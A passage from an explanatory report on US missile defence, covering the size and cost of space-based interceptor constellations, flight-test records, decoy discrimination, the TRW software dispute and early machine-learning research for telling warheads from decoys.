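Here *E* is the radius of the Earth, *L* the latitude of the northernmost field, *R* the interceptor's reach and *r* the radius of the launch area. A large launch area helps the defence because more interceptors are close to some part of it. Multiplying *A* by the number of missiles launched together gives the number of interceptors that must be in orbit. (The text of the study speaks of dividing by the number of missiles, but its results come from multiplying.)

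The silo field near Hami in north-western China lies at about 42 degrees north, has a radius of 25 km and holds 110 silos. An interceptor that travels at 6 km a second and leaves after 30 seconds can reach 960 km there, so the circle has a radius of 985 km and an area of about 3 million square kilometres. The band covers about 345 million square kilometres, which gives an absentee ratio of 113. A defence with one interceptor for each of the 110 missiles therefore needs about 12,450 in orbit.

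Canavan's ratio for a Soviet attack was five, and even the tenfold rise he thought possible would have brought it only to 50.

Lair and colleagues applied the model to three groups of missiles. The main figures below are for a speed of 4 km a second and a release time of 30 seconds. The ranges in brackets cover speeds of 4 to 8 km a second and release times of 15 to 45 seconds.

| Missiles launched together | Time before the deadline | Interceptors in orbit | Cost of the first set, billion dollars | Yearly replacement, billion dollars |
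|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean mobile missiles | 100 s (hypothetical fast burn) | 5,646 (958–9,141) | 24 (15–55) | 4.9 |
| 110 Chinese missiles at Hami | 190 s (estimated burn) | 27,319 (5,950–33,007) | 118 (94–207) | 23.5 |
| 34 Russian Sarmats | 245 s burn plus 100 s | 2,646 (629–2,906) | 11 (10–18) | 2.3 |

Release time matters most when the burn is short. In the North Korean case at 4 km a second, a defence that fires after 15 seconds needs 3,830 interceptors, and one that fires after 45 seconds needs more than twice as many, 9,141.

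The North Korean row assumes a missile that burns for 100 seconds, while the country's present missiles burn for an estimated 170 to 289 seconds. Lair and colleagues chose 100 seconds to show how much burn time matters, without suggesting that North Korea could build such a missile now. Their figure of more than 5,000 interceptors for a handful of missiles therefore applies to a possible future threat. Under the same model, today's missiles would require fewer interceptors.

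The model also allows for no failures. It provides one interceptor per missile, so firing two at each would require twice as many. On the other hand, it spreads the interceptors evenly over the band, while real satellites spend more of their time near its northern and southern edges. Missile fields close to the northern edge would therefore have more interceptors within reach than the model assumes. Canavan and Teller found that their approximation for the band agreed with more exact calculations to within 10 to 20%.

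Even with these reservations, the fleets are large. In Lair and colleagues' results, six of the 27 constellations equal or exceed Starlink, which has about 10,500 satellites, and all six are for defence against China. Their conclusion that most of the constellations do so is therefore overstated.

### When the hit comes late

The fleet in the Russian row is small, with fewer than 3,000 interceptors for 34 heavy missiles, because Lair and colleagues counted another 100 seconds after the engines stop as usable time. The bus releases the warheads and any decoys during those seconds, so an interceptor that arrives near the end destroys an almost empty bus. Lair and colleagues expect most of the warheads to get through. They also estimate that a fleet twice this size would cost about four billion dollars, but their own figures imply about 23 billion.

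The 100-second limit comes from the Defense Science Board, which in 2011 reviewed how a range of American and foreign missiles release their warheads. It treated 100 seconds after burnout as the latest a hit would still help the defence. For many missiles this is too late, because most start releasing objects well before then.

The 600 seconds that Canavan and Teller allowed for the Soviet SS-18 had the same weakness. If an interceptor struck five seconds before that deadline, the missile would already have released nine of its ten warheads. The tenth would probably still land somewhere in the interior of the United States, although not on its target.

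A hit while the engines are burning avoids this problem but may wreck the booster and leave the warhead intact, since its re-entry vehicle is a separate, strongly built object. The warhead then coasts on and falls short of its target. Depending on how far the missile had got, the warhead could land on the attacker's own territory, in an allied country or in a populated area elsewhere along the route, and it could still explode.

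According to Lair and colleagues, the defence must usually hit the missile several seconds to several tens of seconds before burnout to keep a surviving warhead off friendly territory. Interceptors therefore have less time than in the reach calculation. The loss could be large against the Topol, which leaves only 141 seconds to begin with.

Late hits also bring back the problem of telling warheads from decoys. Once the missile's engines stop, the interceptor probably needs additional infrared sensors to find the bus against the cold of space. Once the bus starts releasing its payload, the interceptor also has to choose between the bus and the objects around it. Everything it doesn't destroy continues as a threat cloud, and the collision may have added debris. If the boost layer tended to hit a little late, the interceptors in Alaska would have much the same task as before.

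Attackers can make late hits more likely by building missiles that burn faster. Garwin thought his 100-second missile would need to be only about 5% heavier. Russia reportedly designed the Topol-M, the Topol's successor, with a much faster burn to complicate defences. In 2017 it also tested an arrangement in which each warhead has its own small bus, so that a hit after burnout stops one warhead at most. These measures leave less weight for warheads, and they require a country to replace its missiles, which takes years. But new missiles could make a fleet of interceptors too small soon after the United States had paid for it.

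### What the constellation would cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates a cost of 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years, much more than Lair and colleagues do. This covers one layer of interceptors in orbit and three on the surface, plus the satellites, communications and control systems that connect them. The orbital layer accounts for about 60% of the total.

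TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the budget office on the details of that layer. It has 7,800 satellites and could engage ten missiles at once. With two shots at each missile, 20 interceptors have to be within reach, so the constellation has 390 satellites for every one in position. Each satellite costs $22 million on average, and the whole layer costs $743 billion.

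Most of that money goes on replacements. Interceptors have to orbit low, at roughly 300 to 500 km, to reach a missile in time, and the thin air there brings them down after about five years. The defence would need nearly 1,600 new ones every year, or roughly 30,000 over two decades. Lair and colleagues also assume a five-year life. They doubt that refuelling the satellites in orbit makes sense for thousands of interchangeable spacecraft, since other parts would still fail.

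The two studies differ much more on the price of each satellite than on the number of satellites. The fleet of 5,646 for defending against North Korea is almost three-quarters the size of the budget office's. It costs 24 billion dollars at the outset and about 120 billion over 20 years, a sixth of the budget office's figure. Each satellite, including launch, costs about 4.3 million dollars in the North Korean study and 22 million in the budget office's.

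The two studies reach these prices from opposite assumptions. Lair and colleagues assume that interceptors are cheap to build, at 1.3 million dollars each, but expensive to launch, at today's price of about 4,200 dollars a kilogram, so launching a satellite costs more than twice as much as making it. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that interceptors are expensive to build but that launches cost only 500 dollars a kilogram, the price that new heavy rockets such as Starship may reach. Combining the higher building cost with the higher launch price would give a higher total than either study, and combining the two lower figures would give a lower one.

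Cheap launches won't settle the argument. In an earlier estimate quoted by Breaking Defense, the budget office found that lower launch prices cut the 20-year cost of the cheapest constellation it had studied from 264 billion dollars to 161 billion, and of the most expensive from 831 billion to 542 billion. Ledebuhr's expectations for Starship also imply a launch price of about 500 dollars a kilogram. At that price, launches make up less than 5% of the cost of the layer, so further price cuts would save little.

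An interceptor's weight and building cost matter more, and there is little evidence on either. Ledebuhr assumes 50 kg, while Lair and colleagues use the physicist David Wright's estimate of 95 kg for a fuelled kill vehicle alone. With a booster for 4 km a second and a housing that powers and protects the interceptor, the satellite weighs 715 kg. The total rises to 1,835 kg for 6 km a second and more than five tonnes for 8 km a second. A fleet of the fastest interceptors is therefore the most expensive, even though it is the smallest.

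The figure of 1.3 million dollars is based on a 1991 estimate by congressional auditors, who put the cost of 4,600 Brilliant Pebbles at 2.5 billion dollars, without management and other fees. Lair and colleagues adjusted the unit price for inflation and call the result a best case that is unlikely to come true. Hardware that has been built cost far more. A kill vehicle for the interceptors in Alaska would cost about 60 million dollars at today's prices, and the Clementine probe cost about 91 million without its launch. Manufacturers made these in small numbers, so mass production should lower the price, but the Alaskan kill vehicle's price would have to fall by a factor of more than 40 to reach 1.3 million.

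In 2025, Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 2,000 interceptors of 40 to 80 kg for 25 billion dollars, or about 12 million each, including development but not launch. Wright judged the interceptors far too light. If he is right, either the speed or the price in the proposal is wrong.

The budget office may have assumed too short a release time. It does not state one, but Lair and colleagues could reproduce its results only with an optimistic release time of about 15 seconds. A slower response would require more than 7,800 satellites for the same ten missiles. The estimate also excludes protecting the satellites against attack, which TWZ expects to add to the cost.

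The American Physical Society's 2025 report considered a narrower threat of one North Korean missile, or ten launched in rapid succession, over the next 15 years. The budget office also assumed an attack of ten missiles. The report left out multiple and manoeuvring warheads and the forces of Russia and China. It calls the basic difficulty of boost-phase defence the "reach-versus-time challenge" and, according to Lair and colleagues, still treats interceptors of about 4 km a second as reasonable. It found that the ability of US systems to stop even this limited threat is low and will probably stay low throughout the period.

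General Guetlein has objected that the Congressional Budget Office used bad data. He may be right, but the office worked from the executive order because the Pentagon has not published what it intends to deploy or in what numbers. Guetlein is one of the few people who could supply better data. The office suggested two reasons why the Pentagon's figure of 185 billion dollars is so much lower than its own. Golden Dome may be more limited than the order implies, or other military budgets may pay for part of it.

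The narrower aims that Guetlein described in September fit the first explanation, but they would do little to shrink the orbital layer, because the budget office had already designed it for only ten missiles from a regional adversary. The office said that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with their current forces.

Guetlein told lawmakers in the spring that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if the Pentagon could not make them affordable, Defense One reported. Without interceptors in orbit, the budget office's total falls to 448 billion dollars.

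### Interceptors in orbit for the midcourse phase

Dropping the boost-phase interceptors would not necessarily mean dropping weapons in orbit, because the Space Force also wants orbital interceptors for midcourse. The budget office's 1.2 trillion dollar estimate does not include them. Midcourse interceptors would have up to 20 or 30 minutes to reach a target instead of two or three, so the absentee ratio would be far lower and release time would matter much less.

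But these midcourse interceptors would face decoys, as Griffin accepts. If cost pushes Golden Dome from boost-phase to midcourse interception, its orbital layer will depend on the sensors and software for telling warheads from decoys that boost-phase defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What anyone has tested

No country is publicly known to have shot down a missile from orbit. The United States came closest to trying with a satellite called NFIRE. The Missile Defense Agency originally planned for it to fire a small projectile at an incoming warhead, but removed the projectile from the mission after critics called it a step towards weapons in space. NFIRE flew from 2007 to 2015 with instruments that gathered data on missiles while their engines were burning.

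Golden Dome's contractors have so far worked on the ground. The tests they completed by August 2026 included sending sensor data to an interceptor and checking its engines, according to Sputnik's *美国“金穹”反导系统首次测试成功* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, and the Pentagon has released little about what the tests involved. Such checks are necessary, but they don't test whether an interceptor can chase an accelerating missile.

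The next step is to test a space-based interceptor in flight. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said on 9 December that the United States was working to do so in 2027, according to The News International's *US plans major space weapon test in 2027* (2026). Funding for the test is uncertain. *US Air Force confirms space weapons testing amid China’s own acceleration* (Stassis, 2026) reports that his department has also confirmed it is testing weapons in space, but these are not known to include missile interceptors.

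China may have fired at a missile from orbit before the United States. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that a Chinese satellite had fired a projectile at a missile in late October (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The satellite, Shiyan-33, is about the size of an SUV and had been in orbit since March. Reuters could not find out whether the projectile hit or where the missile came from. The article gives 2028 as the date of the first American test, a year later than Meink's date.

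Independent observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan in northern China on 31 October, but Trevithick (2026) calls the connection unconfirmed in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*. The Pentagon has acknowledged a Chinese space weapon test without saying that the target was a missile (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). China responded that it favours the peaceful use of space (Geo News, 2026, *China 'tested new space weapon' in orbit in October*).

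If the Reuters account is right, the test is important evidence about the interceptor but little evidence about the constellation. The Straits Times describes an attempt in mid-flight but does not specify whether the missile's engines were still burning, so it could have been a boost-phase or a midcourse attempt. China controlled both the satellite and the missile, so it could launch the missile when the satellite was overhead. A defender could not choose when an enemy launched, and would need thousands of satellites and a release time of well under a minute. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that China would "run into the same problems" as Golden Dome, because the Earth moves beneath the satellites.

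## What flight tests and the TRW dispute show about discrimination

In the test that Reuters reported, China controlled both the interceptor and its target, as the United States does when it tests Ground-based Midcourse Defense. The defenders therefore know in advance how every object in the threat cloud will look, which they probably would not in a real attack. How much the tests can show about discrimination depends on how much of that knowledge engineers load into the interceptor.

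### Eleven hits in 20 tests

Since October 1999 the United States has tried to destroy a mock warhead with this system in 20 flight tests and has succeeded in 11. Wright (2019) reviewed the first 18 for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* and counted nine successes. Both later tests, in March 2019 and December 2023, succeeded. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, lists no attempt in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

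The Missile Defense Agency's count is one higher because it treats a September 2006 test as a success, although the kill vehicle struck the mock warhead a glancing blow that did not destroy it. Michael Gilmore, a former head of the testing office, scored the test "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. Trimble's *MDA Acknowledges Double-Counting On Intercept Test Fact Sheet* reports that the agency also corrected a fact sheet claiming 12 successes in 19 tests after acknowledging that it had counted one of them twice.

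| Years | Tests | Warheads destroyed | Decoys near the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | One to three in the successful tests |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | Interceptors failed early |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Planned, but the interceptors failed |
| 2014–2017 | 2 | 2 | Apparently two in 2014 and one in 2017 |
| 2019–2023 | 2 | 2 | Later than Wright's survey |

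The Missile Defense Agency often quotes a broader figure that covers all its systems that destroy targets by collision. Its *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) lists 86 hits in 105 attempts since 2001, and by December 2021 the agency's count was 92 in 112, or 82%. Most of those attempts involved systems built to stop shorter-range missiles, so the figure is a poor guide to the defence of the US mainland.

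Neither success rate measures discrimination, because the test record is mostly evidence about whether the hardware works. Of the first 18 tests, eight failed without the kill vehicle touching the target, and Wright attributes none of these failures to picking the wrong object. In January 2000 the kill vehicle's sensor had problems. In July 2000 and again in 2013 the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. Three interceptors failed early in their tests between 2002 and 2005, and faults in the kill vehicle spoiled both tests in 2010.

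### Decoys that looked different

Decoys were present in seven of the nine successes that Wright counts, and each time the kill vehicle hit the mock warhead. These hits are weak evidence of discrimination because, according to Wright, the kill vehicle's infrared sensor could easily tell both the balloon decoys and the target missile's spent upper stage from the warhead by their brightness. The sensor had flown past a wider range of objects in 1997 and 1998, and Wright reports that the later tests left out those that had proved hard to distinguish.

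Before launch, engineers also loaded the kill vehicle with data on how each object was expected to look. According to a Pentagon briefing, the kill vehicle in the first intercept test detected the balloon first and identified it without having to compare the two objects.

The importance of this information became clear during a test in July 2000, when a television crew was filming General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's missile defence organization. When he learned that the balloon had not inflated properly, he said this was "a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The kill vehicle never separated from its booster, so the test did not show how serious the problem would have been.

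Other conditions were favourable too. In a 2001 test the objects stayed together in the sensor's field of view until late in the approach, which gave the sensor more time to observe them all. In 2017 the mock warhead flew so steadily that its signal did not fluctuate. No decoys were near the warhead in the three tests between 2006 and 2008. The agency left them out of the first two because the missiles were flying a new route, and in the third the decoys did not deploy.

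Wright's organization has criticized the programme for decades, but he draws mainly on Pentagon briefings, official reports and videos from the sensors. In its report to Congress on the 2014 test, the agency rated the discrimination task near the minimum level. The testing office found that none of the tests from 2010 to 2014 involved complex countermeasures. The office now judges that the system can cope with a small number of missiles using simple countermeasures, which is consistent with this evidence.

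Easy tests leave open whether the system would pass a hard one, and there have been too few of them to settle much in any case. A defence that picked the right object only 65% of the time would still get seven right in a row about once in 20 tries (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Seven correct choices would therefore be modest evidence of reliability even if the decoys had been convincing.

### Why the agency kept the targets simple

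The programme had planned to fly the mock warhead with eight decoys in the first two intercept tests, as it had in the sensor flights of 1997 and 1998, but only one balloon flew with it. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) traces the change to a panel led by Larry Welch, president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which reviewed the Pentagon's missile defence tests in 1998. The panel concluded that no American programme had yet shown that it could reliably hit a warhead, and advised the Pentagon to master simple targets before adding decoys.

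Officials and contractors disagreed about cutting the number of decoys. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle the programme eventually used, wanted to keep them all because removing any meant revising its software, and it was confident of finding the warhead anyway. One senior official opposed the cut because the system needed a fuller test. Boeing and TRW, a contractor that wrote software for Boeing's rival kill vehicle, proposed keeping three balloons. They pointed out that some decoys had behaved unexpectedly in earlier flights and that others were not part of the threat the system initially had to meet. Another official said the programme was not worried about discrimination at the time because the "nations of concern" it was preparing for could build only simple targets.

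Welch's panel would have removed the decoys altogether, and the programme kept one as a compromise. This was reasonable for a first test. If the kill vehicle had missed a warhead surrounded by eight decoys, engineers would have had to work out whether steering or discrimination was at fault. But the argument for simple tests weakens as a system matures. The United States announced in December 2002 that it intended to deploy the system, and put the first interceptors in silos in 2004, before it had tested them against anything harder.

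In August 2000, the testing office made 50 recommendations on the test programme. GAO's *Missile Defense* found that the agency was addressing most of those on flight testing but would not complete many of them before it began fielding the system in September 2004.

More recently, according to DOT&E, the agency has often designed flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability instead of reproducing the conditions of an attack. Shortages of money and equipment have also limited testing. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flights. The agency has since received the money to replace one of the ships that support these tests and part of the money to replace a second, but it does not expect the new ships to be fully operational until the 2030 and 2031 fiscal years. It has also begun to redesign its test programme to fly more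 often.

The agency also answers that flight tests partly serve to supply data for computer models, which can then explore many more situations than it could afford to fly. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) that models are not suited to simulating conditions that no live test has covered. Its examples include a wide range of approach speeds and angles, targets not lit by the sun, and several interceptors fired at one target. The agency has since tested the last of these, firing two interceptors at one target in March 2019.

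### What a realistic test would need

Wright's criticism implies that the people who program the kill vehicle should not know exactly what the target missile will release. They could know something about it, as they would from intelligence about a real opponent. JASON wanted independent teams to design and fly countermeasures, and those teams could keep their designs from the defenders until after the test.

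DOT&E has asked for more varied tests, with realistic countermeasures, larger attacks, electronic interference, debris from earlier interceptions, and several parts of the defence working together. It also wants the agency to develop targets whose properties testers can change step by step. Testing with these targets would show how far the real threat can differ from the expected one before performance suffers, which is what a commander relying on advance information would most need to know.

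Realistic models matter as much, because most of the evidence will always come from them. The testing office reports that independent experts' checks of the agency's models are progressing faster, but that significant gaps remain, including in the models of debris after an interception. The agency was building a digital simulation of the whole defence until it withdrew the funding in the 2024 fiscal year. The testing office says nobody can fully assess how effective the system is without such a tool.

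In a June 2025 flight test, the Long Range Discrimination Radar tracked a target and the objects around it for a simulated interception, which was a useful check that the parts work together. The testing office approved the plan but did not observe the flight, and it does not say in its public account that the radar identified the warhead. It does say there that an older Navy radar discriminated a hypersonic vehicle in another test, so the omission may be meaningful, although the office puts its fuller findings in a classified report.

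Golden Dome's first large-scale tests focused on software and on new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

### A sensor flight in June 1997

Flight tests show which object the kill vehicle hit but very little about how its software chose it. Outsiders have had a detailed look at one discrimination program, and only because an engineer sued the company that wrote it. In the 1990s Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build the kill vehicle, and TRW was writing the software to pick out the warhead for Boeing's version. Much of what the public knows about that software comes from two reports that GAO published on the same day in February 2002. One is the report on the test flight that also describes the Welch panel. The other, *Missile Defense* (2002), has the same main title and examines the engineer's allegations.

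On 24 June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys, without trying to hit them. The sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds, and TRW ran its software on the recorded data afterwards. For each object, the program extracted features of the signal and compared them with reference data, the features engineers expected each type of object to show. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the mock warhead ranked first.

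The sensor had not worked well. An obstruction in the flow of cooling gas kept its detectors too warm, and a faulty power supply added electrical noise that looked like objects that were not there. The rate of these false alarms was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. A rate that high could overwhelm automatic tracking software, but the software was not yet ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the real objects by hand. GAO hired experts at Utah State University, who found Boeing's design sound and blamed most of the false alarms on the power supply. They judged that the heat had degraded the sensor in several ways but not severely, cutting its detection range by about 7%.

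Boeing had known about both faults before the launch and had decided not to judge the sensor by most of its own requirements. Its August 1997 report described the faults but called the sensor's performance "excellent". When the auditors asked it to explain, the company said it knew of no other sensor that could have produced useful data under those conditions.

The more important limitation was in the software. TRW's first reports of success relied on only about a third of the signals, from a 17-second stretch in the middle of the observation. The company said the earlier signals were interrupted while the sensor's temperature fluctuated, which would have forced the program to restart. Accounts differed more on why it had left out the last seconds. One was that objects were leaving the sensor's view, but the auditors found that TRW had also dropped several seconds of data from before this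 began. Boeing said the images had started to blur.

Those last seconds mattered because the program's confidence in its answer was falling. A later analysis included a few more of them, in which one decoy rose in rank, although the mock warhead stayed on top. TRW then changed the model that generated its reference data, and with the new data the program gave the warhead more weight. Engineers routinely correct a model after an experiment, but a defence could not correct its reference data after seeing the enemy's missile. Success with the revised data was therefore weaker evidence than success with the original prediction would have been.

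### The charges of Schwartz and Postol

TRW hired Nira Schwartz as a senior engineer in September 1995. She helped evaluate an addition to the software based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. In February 1996 she told the company that the addition could not extract the features needed to recognize various objects, and she demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims and keep part of any money recovered. She later added the charge that TRW had misrepresented its main software and the results of the 1997 flight.

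By then TRW had dropped the disputed addition, in October 1996, because the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it. TRW said the basic software would do well enough alone. The broader question was still whether the basic software could tell the warhead from the decoys.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, took up this question after hearing of Schwartz's claims. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the objects in the 1997 flight had shown no differences the sensor could use to identify the warhead, and that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. He accused the programme and its contractors of tampering with the data and cutting the number of decoys in later tests to conceal this.

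If Postol was right, no improvement to the software could have made it reliable, because the sensor's measurements did not contain the information needed to tell warheads from decoys.

### What the reviewers found

Three groups of reviewers looked at the software or the flight. None of them reran the whole analysis from the raw data.

In 1997 Nichols Research, a contractor that already advised the programme office, tested TRW's program on 48 simulated attacks, and the program met Boeing's requirements in 45. Nichols warned that the simulated threats were simple and that it had supplied the program with perfect information about how each warhead and decoy would look. None of the 48 cases was as complex as the collection of objects in the June flight, and that collection was more complex than the contractors had to design for. Nichols had also planned to run the program on the flight data,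 but told GAO that it lacked the resources.

A criminal investigator working on Schwartz's case doubted that Nichols was independent enough, so the programme office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group drawn from government-funded laboratories. Five scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the Aerospace Corporation had two months to do the review. They wrote their own version of the main parts of the program and obtained essentially the same results as TRW.

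In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, with some weaknesses. It also called the software fragile, because performance could fall sharply if the reference data did not closely match the signals the sensor collected. The team cautioned that good advance knowledge of the targets might not always be available. It predicted that the software would find the warhead in the next test as long as the objects deployed as expected. Objects had failed to do so in earlier flights, including the one in June 1997, when one balloon inflated only partly. Machine-learning software would learn what to expect from examples instead, but those examples would also have to resemble the real targets.

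The team's agreement with TRW offers limited reassurance because the team used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed and built its reference data from 200 TRW simulations. Any errors in that material would have carried over into the team's check. One member told the auditors that this approach was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data.

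GAO concluded that neither Nichols nor the team had proved or disproved TRW's claim, and it did not repeat the analysis itself. It found that the contractors' reports, taken together, had disclosed the main problems to the officials in charge, but that words such as "success" and "excellent" could be misunderstood. It also consulted Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed. He thought that warheads and decoys probably do look different in infrared light, but that using the differences would require predicting them accurately and matching the predictions with measurements in space.

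The auditors traced the decision to leave some decoys out of later tests to the Welch panel's advice, and they did not support Postol's account of the motive. Whatever the motive, those tests did not include the objects that were difficult to tell from warheads.

The FBI had meanwhile looked into Postol's accusations at the request of 53 members of Congress. In 2001 it found no basis for the claim that anyone had altered the data, and it treated the question of whether the system could tell warheads from decoys as a scientific dispute, not a crime. The Pentagon and the contractors dismissed the auditors' findings as irrelevant because the programme had since chosen a different design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. Boeing, which became lead contractor in 1998, had chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own, and the Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's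 in 2000. But Wright's account of the later tests shows that the Raytheon vehicle also relied on stored information about the targets, so the warning about advance knowledge still applied.

### How the lawsuit and the MIT inquiry ended

The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit, relying mainly on the two scientific reviews. The criminal investigation closed that August without charges, although its lead investigator still believed that TRW had misrepresented its software. Schwartz continued the suit without the government. In February 2003 Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley, who had written the modern version of the False Claims Act, warned the attorney general against misusing secrecy in her case (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003). A court dismissed the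 suit that year, partly because the Pentagon had invoked the state secrets privilege and refused to hand over classified documents, so the dismissal did not settle whether the software worked.

In 2001 Postol asked the president of MIT, which runs the Lincoln Laboratory, to investigate what he called scientific fraud in the engineering team's review. Edward Crawley, the professor who conducted a preliminary inquiry, first concluded in a draft report that no further investigation was needed. After hearing Postol's objections, he recommended a full investigation of six unresolved points. The Missile Defense Agency would not let MIT see the classified documents, and the matter stalled until the Pentagon agreed in 2006 to investigate it itself.

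*Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007) reports no misconduct on any of the six points. Brendan Godfrey directed the Air Force's office for basic research, and Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin and a former member of MIT's governing board, advised him. They interviewed almost 50 people and had full access to secret material. Godfrey thought the team should have discussed the sensor's faults, but accepted that its report was for about ten readers who already knew of them.

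Godfrey also examined the disputed last seconds of data. Critics believed that 11 more seconds were usable and that, with them, the software would have ended up choosing a decoy. An analysis for Godfrey found about seven usable seconds, in which the program still ranked the mock warhead first, although the probability it assigned to one decoy rose significantly. Godfrey rejected one of Postol's technical objections, that the signals contained no regular oscillation for the Kalman filter to find, because the data the team had used did contain one.

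Other findings supported the critics. Godfrey called the team's summary of the software "generous" given the faults listed elsewhere in its report. He judged that official claims about what the flight had demonstrated seemed "overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them. Augustine stressed in his foreword that the investigation had not assessed whether discrimination in space was feasible.

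MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges* reports that the under secretary of defence responsible for the case ruled all six allegations unsubstantiated and that MIT cleared the two scientists. Postol told MIT's student newspaper that the investigation "basically verifies every allegation I have made" and yet found no misconduct. One of the accused scientists called the affair "an unnecessary burden on me and my family" (The Tech's *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007)). In 2005, someone at GAO who had worked on its 2002 reports accused the office of suppressing evidence of false statements by the contractor. GAO denied the accusation.

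Much of the dispute was about honesty, and investigators largely cleared the people involved on that point. On the technical question, TRW's program identified the mock warhead in a selected part of one flight, using data from a faulty sensor and reference data that the company had revised. Reviewers who used much of the same material got the same answer. These results weaken Postol's claim that the objects were indistinguishable, but they are far from showing that the program could have picked out a warhead it had not been prepared for.

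### Missile attacks since 2022

Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have since given defenders a great deal of experience against real missiles, which tests cannot replace, but they have produced little public evidence on decoys. According to CSIS, some of the Russian missiles shot down in Ukraine carried countermeasures. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, cannot say how the Patriot system has performed there because it reports that it does not have access to the Army's data.

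In the Middle East, American destroyers engaged Iranian missiles in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The Army's THAAD batteries, which can intercept inside or outside the atmosphere, fired at Iranian and Houthi missiles, and Patriot batteries defended an air base in Qatar against an Iranian salvo. The testing office's public account of these engagements does not mention decoys, but it says the Missile Defense Agency analysed the fighting at length and used the results to improve its software. That analysis might contain evidence on how well sensors separate warheads from other objects, but the agency has not published it.

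The destroyers are the closest comparison to defending the US mainland, because some of their interceptors strike above the atmosphere. But Iran's missiles have much shorter ranges than intercontinental ones, so defenders have a shorter midcourse phase and can place their radars closer. Patriot works inside the atmosphere, so its successes are evidence about speed, coordination and reliability.

Repeated attacks also let defenders learn, because engineers can measure the missiles the enemy actually uses in the first salvo and update the software before the next one. The TRW reviews suggest this could help a great deal, since the program most needed accurate reference data. A country facing a nuclear strike can't count on a second chance, so it would have to rely on intelligence and whatever its sensors had recorded during the attacker's flight tests.

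## What machine learning could add and what is known of its use

TRW's program ranked objects by comparing their signals with reference data that engineers had prepared in advance. Reviewers warned that its performance could fall sharply if the real objects did not match that data. With machine learning, engineers do not have to decide which features of a signal matter, but the classifier learns from examples, so it still needs advance information about the enemy's warheads and decoys.

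### Learning from examples

To write a classifier by hand, engineers use physics to work out how a warhead should look to a radar or an infrared sensor, choose the features that should set it apart, and write rules for scoring each object. Technology Service Corporation, a contractor that has worked on discrimination for the Missile Defense Agency, calls its techniques "physics-based".

A learned classifier is a program trained on measurements, each with a label such as "warhead" or "debris". During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the program's internal settings so that its guesses better match the labels. Developers then test it on examples they kept out of training. Because nobody specifies which patterns to look for, the program may find combinations of small differences that no engineer would have thought to write down.

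A machine learning program may also learn patterns that are accidents of its training examples. Suppose one team writes the part of a simulator that imitates warheads, another writes the part that imitates debris, and the warhead signals happen to contain slightly less random noise. A program trained on this simulator could learn that less noise means a warhead. It would do very well on the examples the developers had held back for testing, which share the flaw, but fail in space.

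A learned classifier's reported confidence also depends on the mix of examples it was trained on. Suppose half the training examples were warheads, and the classifier gives an object a 90% chance of being a warhead, or odds of nine to one. In a cloud with one warhead and 30 other objects, there are 30 other objects per warhead, compared with one in training. The odds therefore fall to nine to 30, a true chance of about 23%. Developers can correct for this if they know roughly how many objects the attacker will release.

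### The Missile Defense Agency's research

The Missile Defense Agency has been spending money on machine learning since at least the 2018 fiscal year, when it put an extra 2.6 million dollars into computing infrastructure to develop and test it, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists "deep learning algorithms for missile discrimination" among the plans for the following year. Deep learning is machine learning with large neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple calculations.

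That line is one item in a long list that also includes batteries and propellants, and the agency did not give its cost. The advanced research programme it belonged to had 42.6 million dollars that year, more than half of which Congress had added for defence against hypersonic weapons. The agency entered "N/A" under performance metrics for the whole programme.

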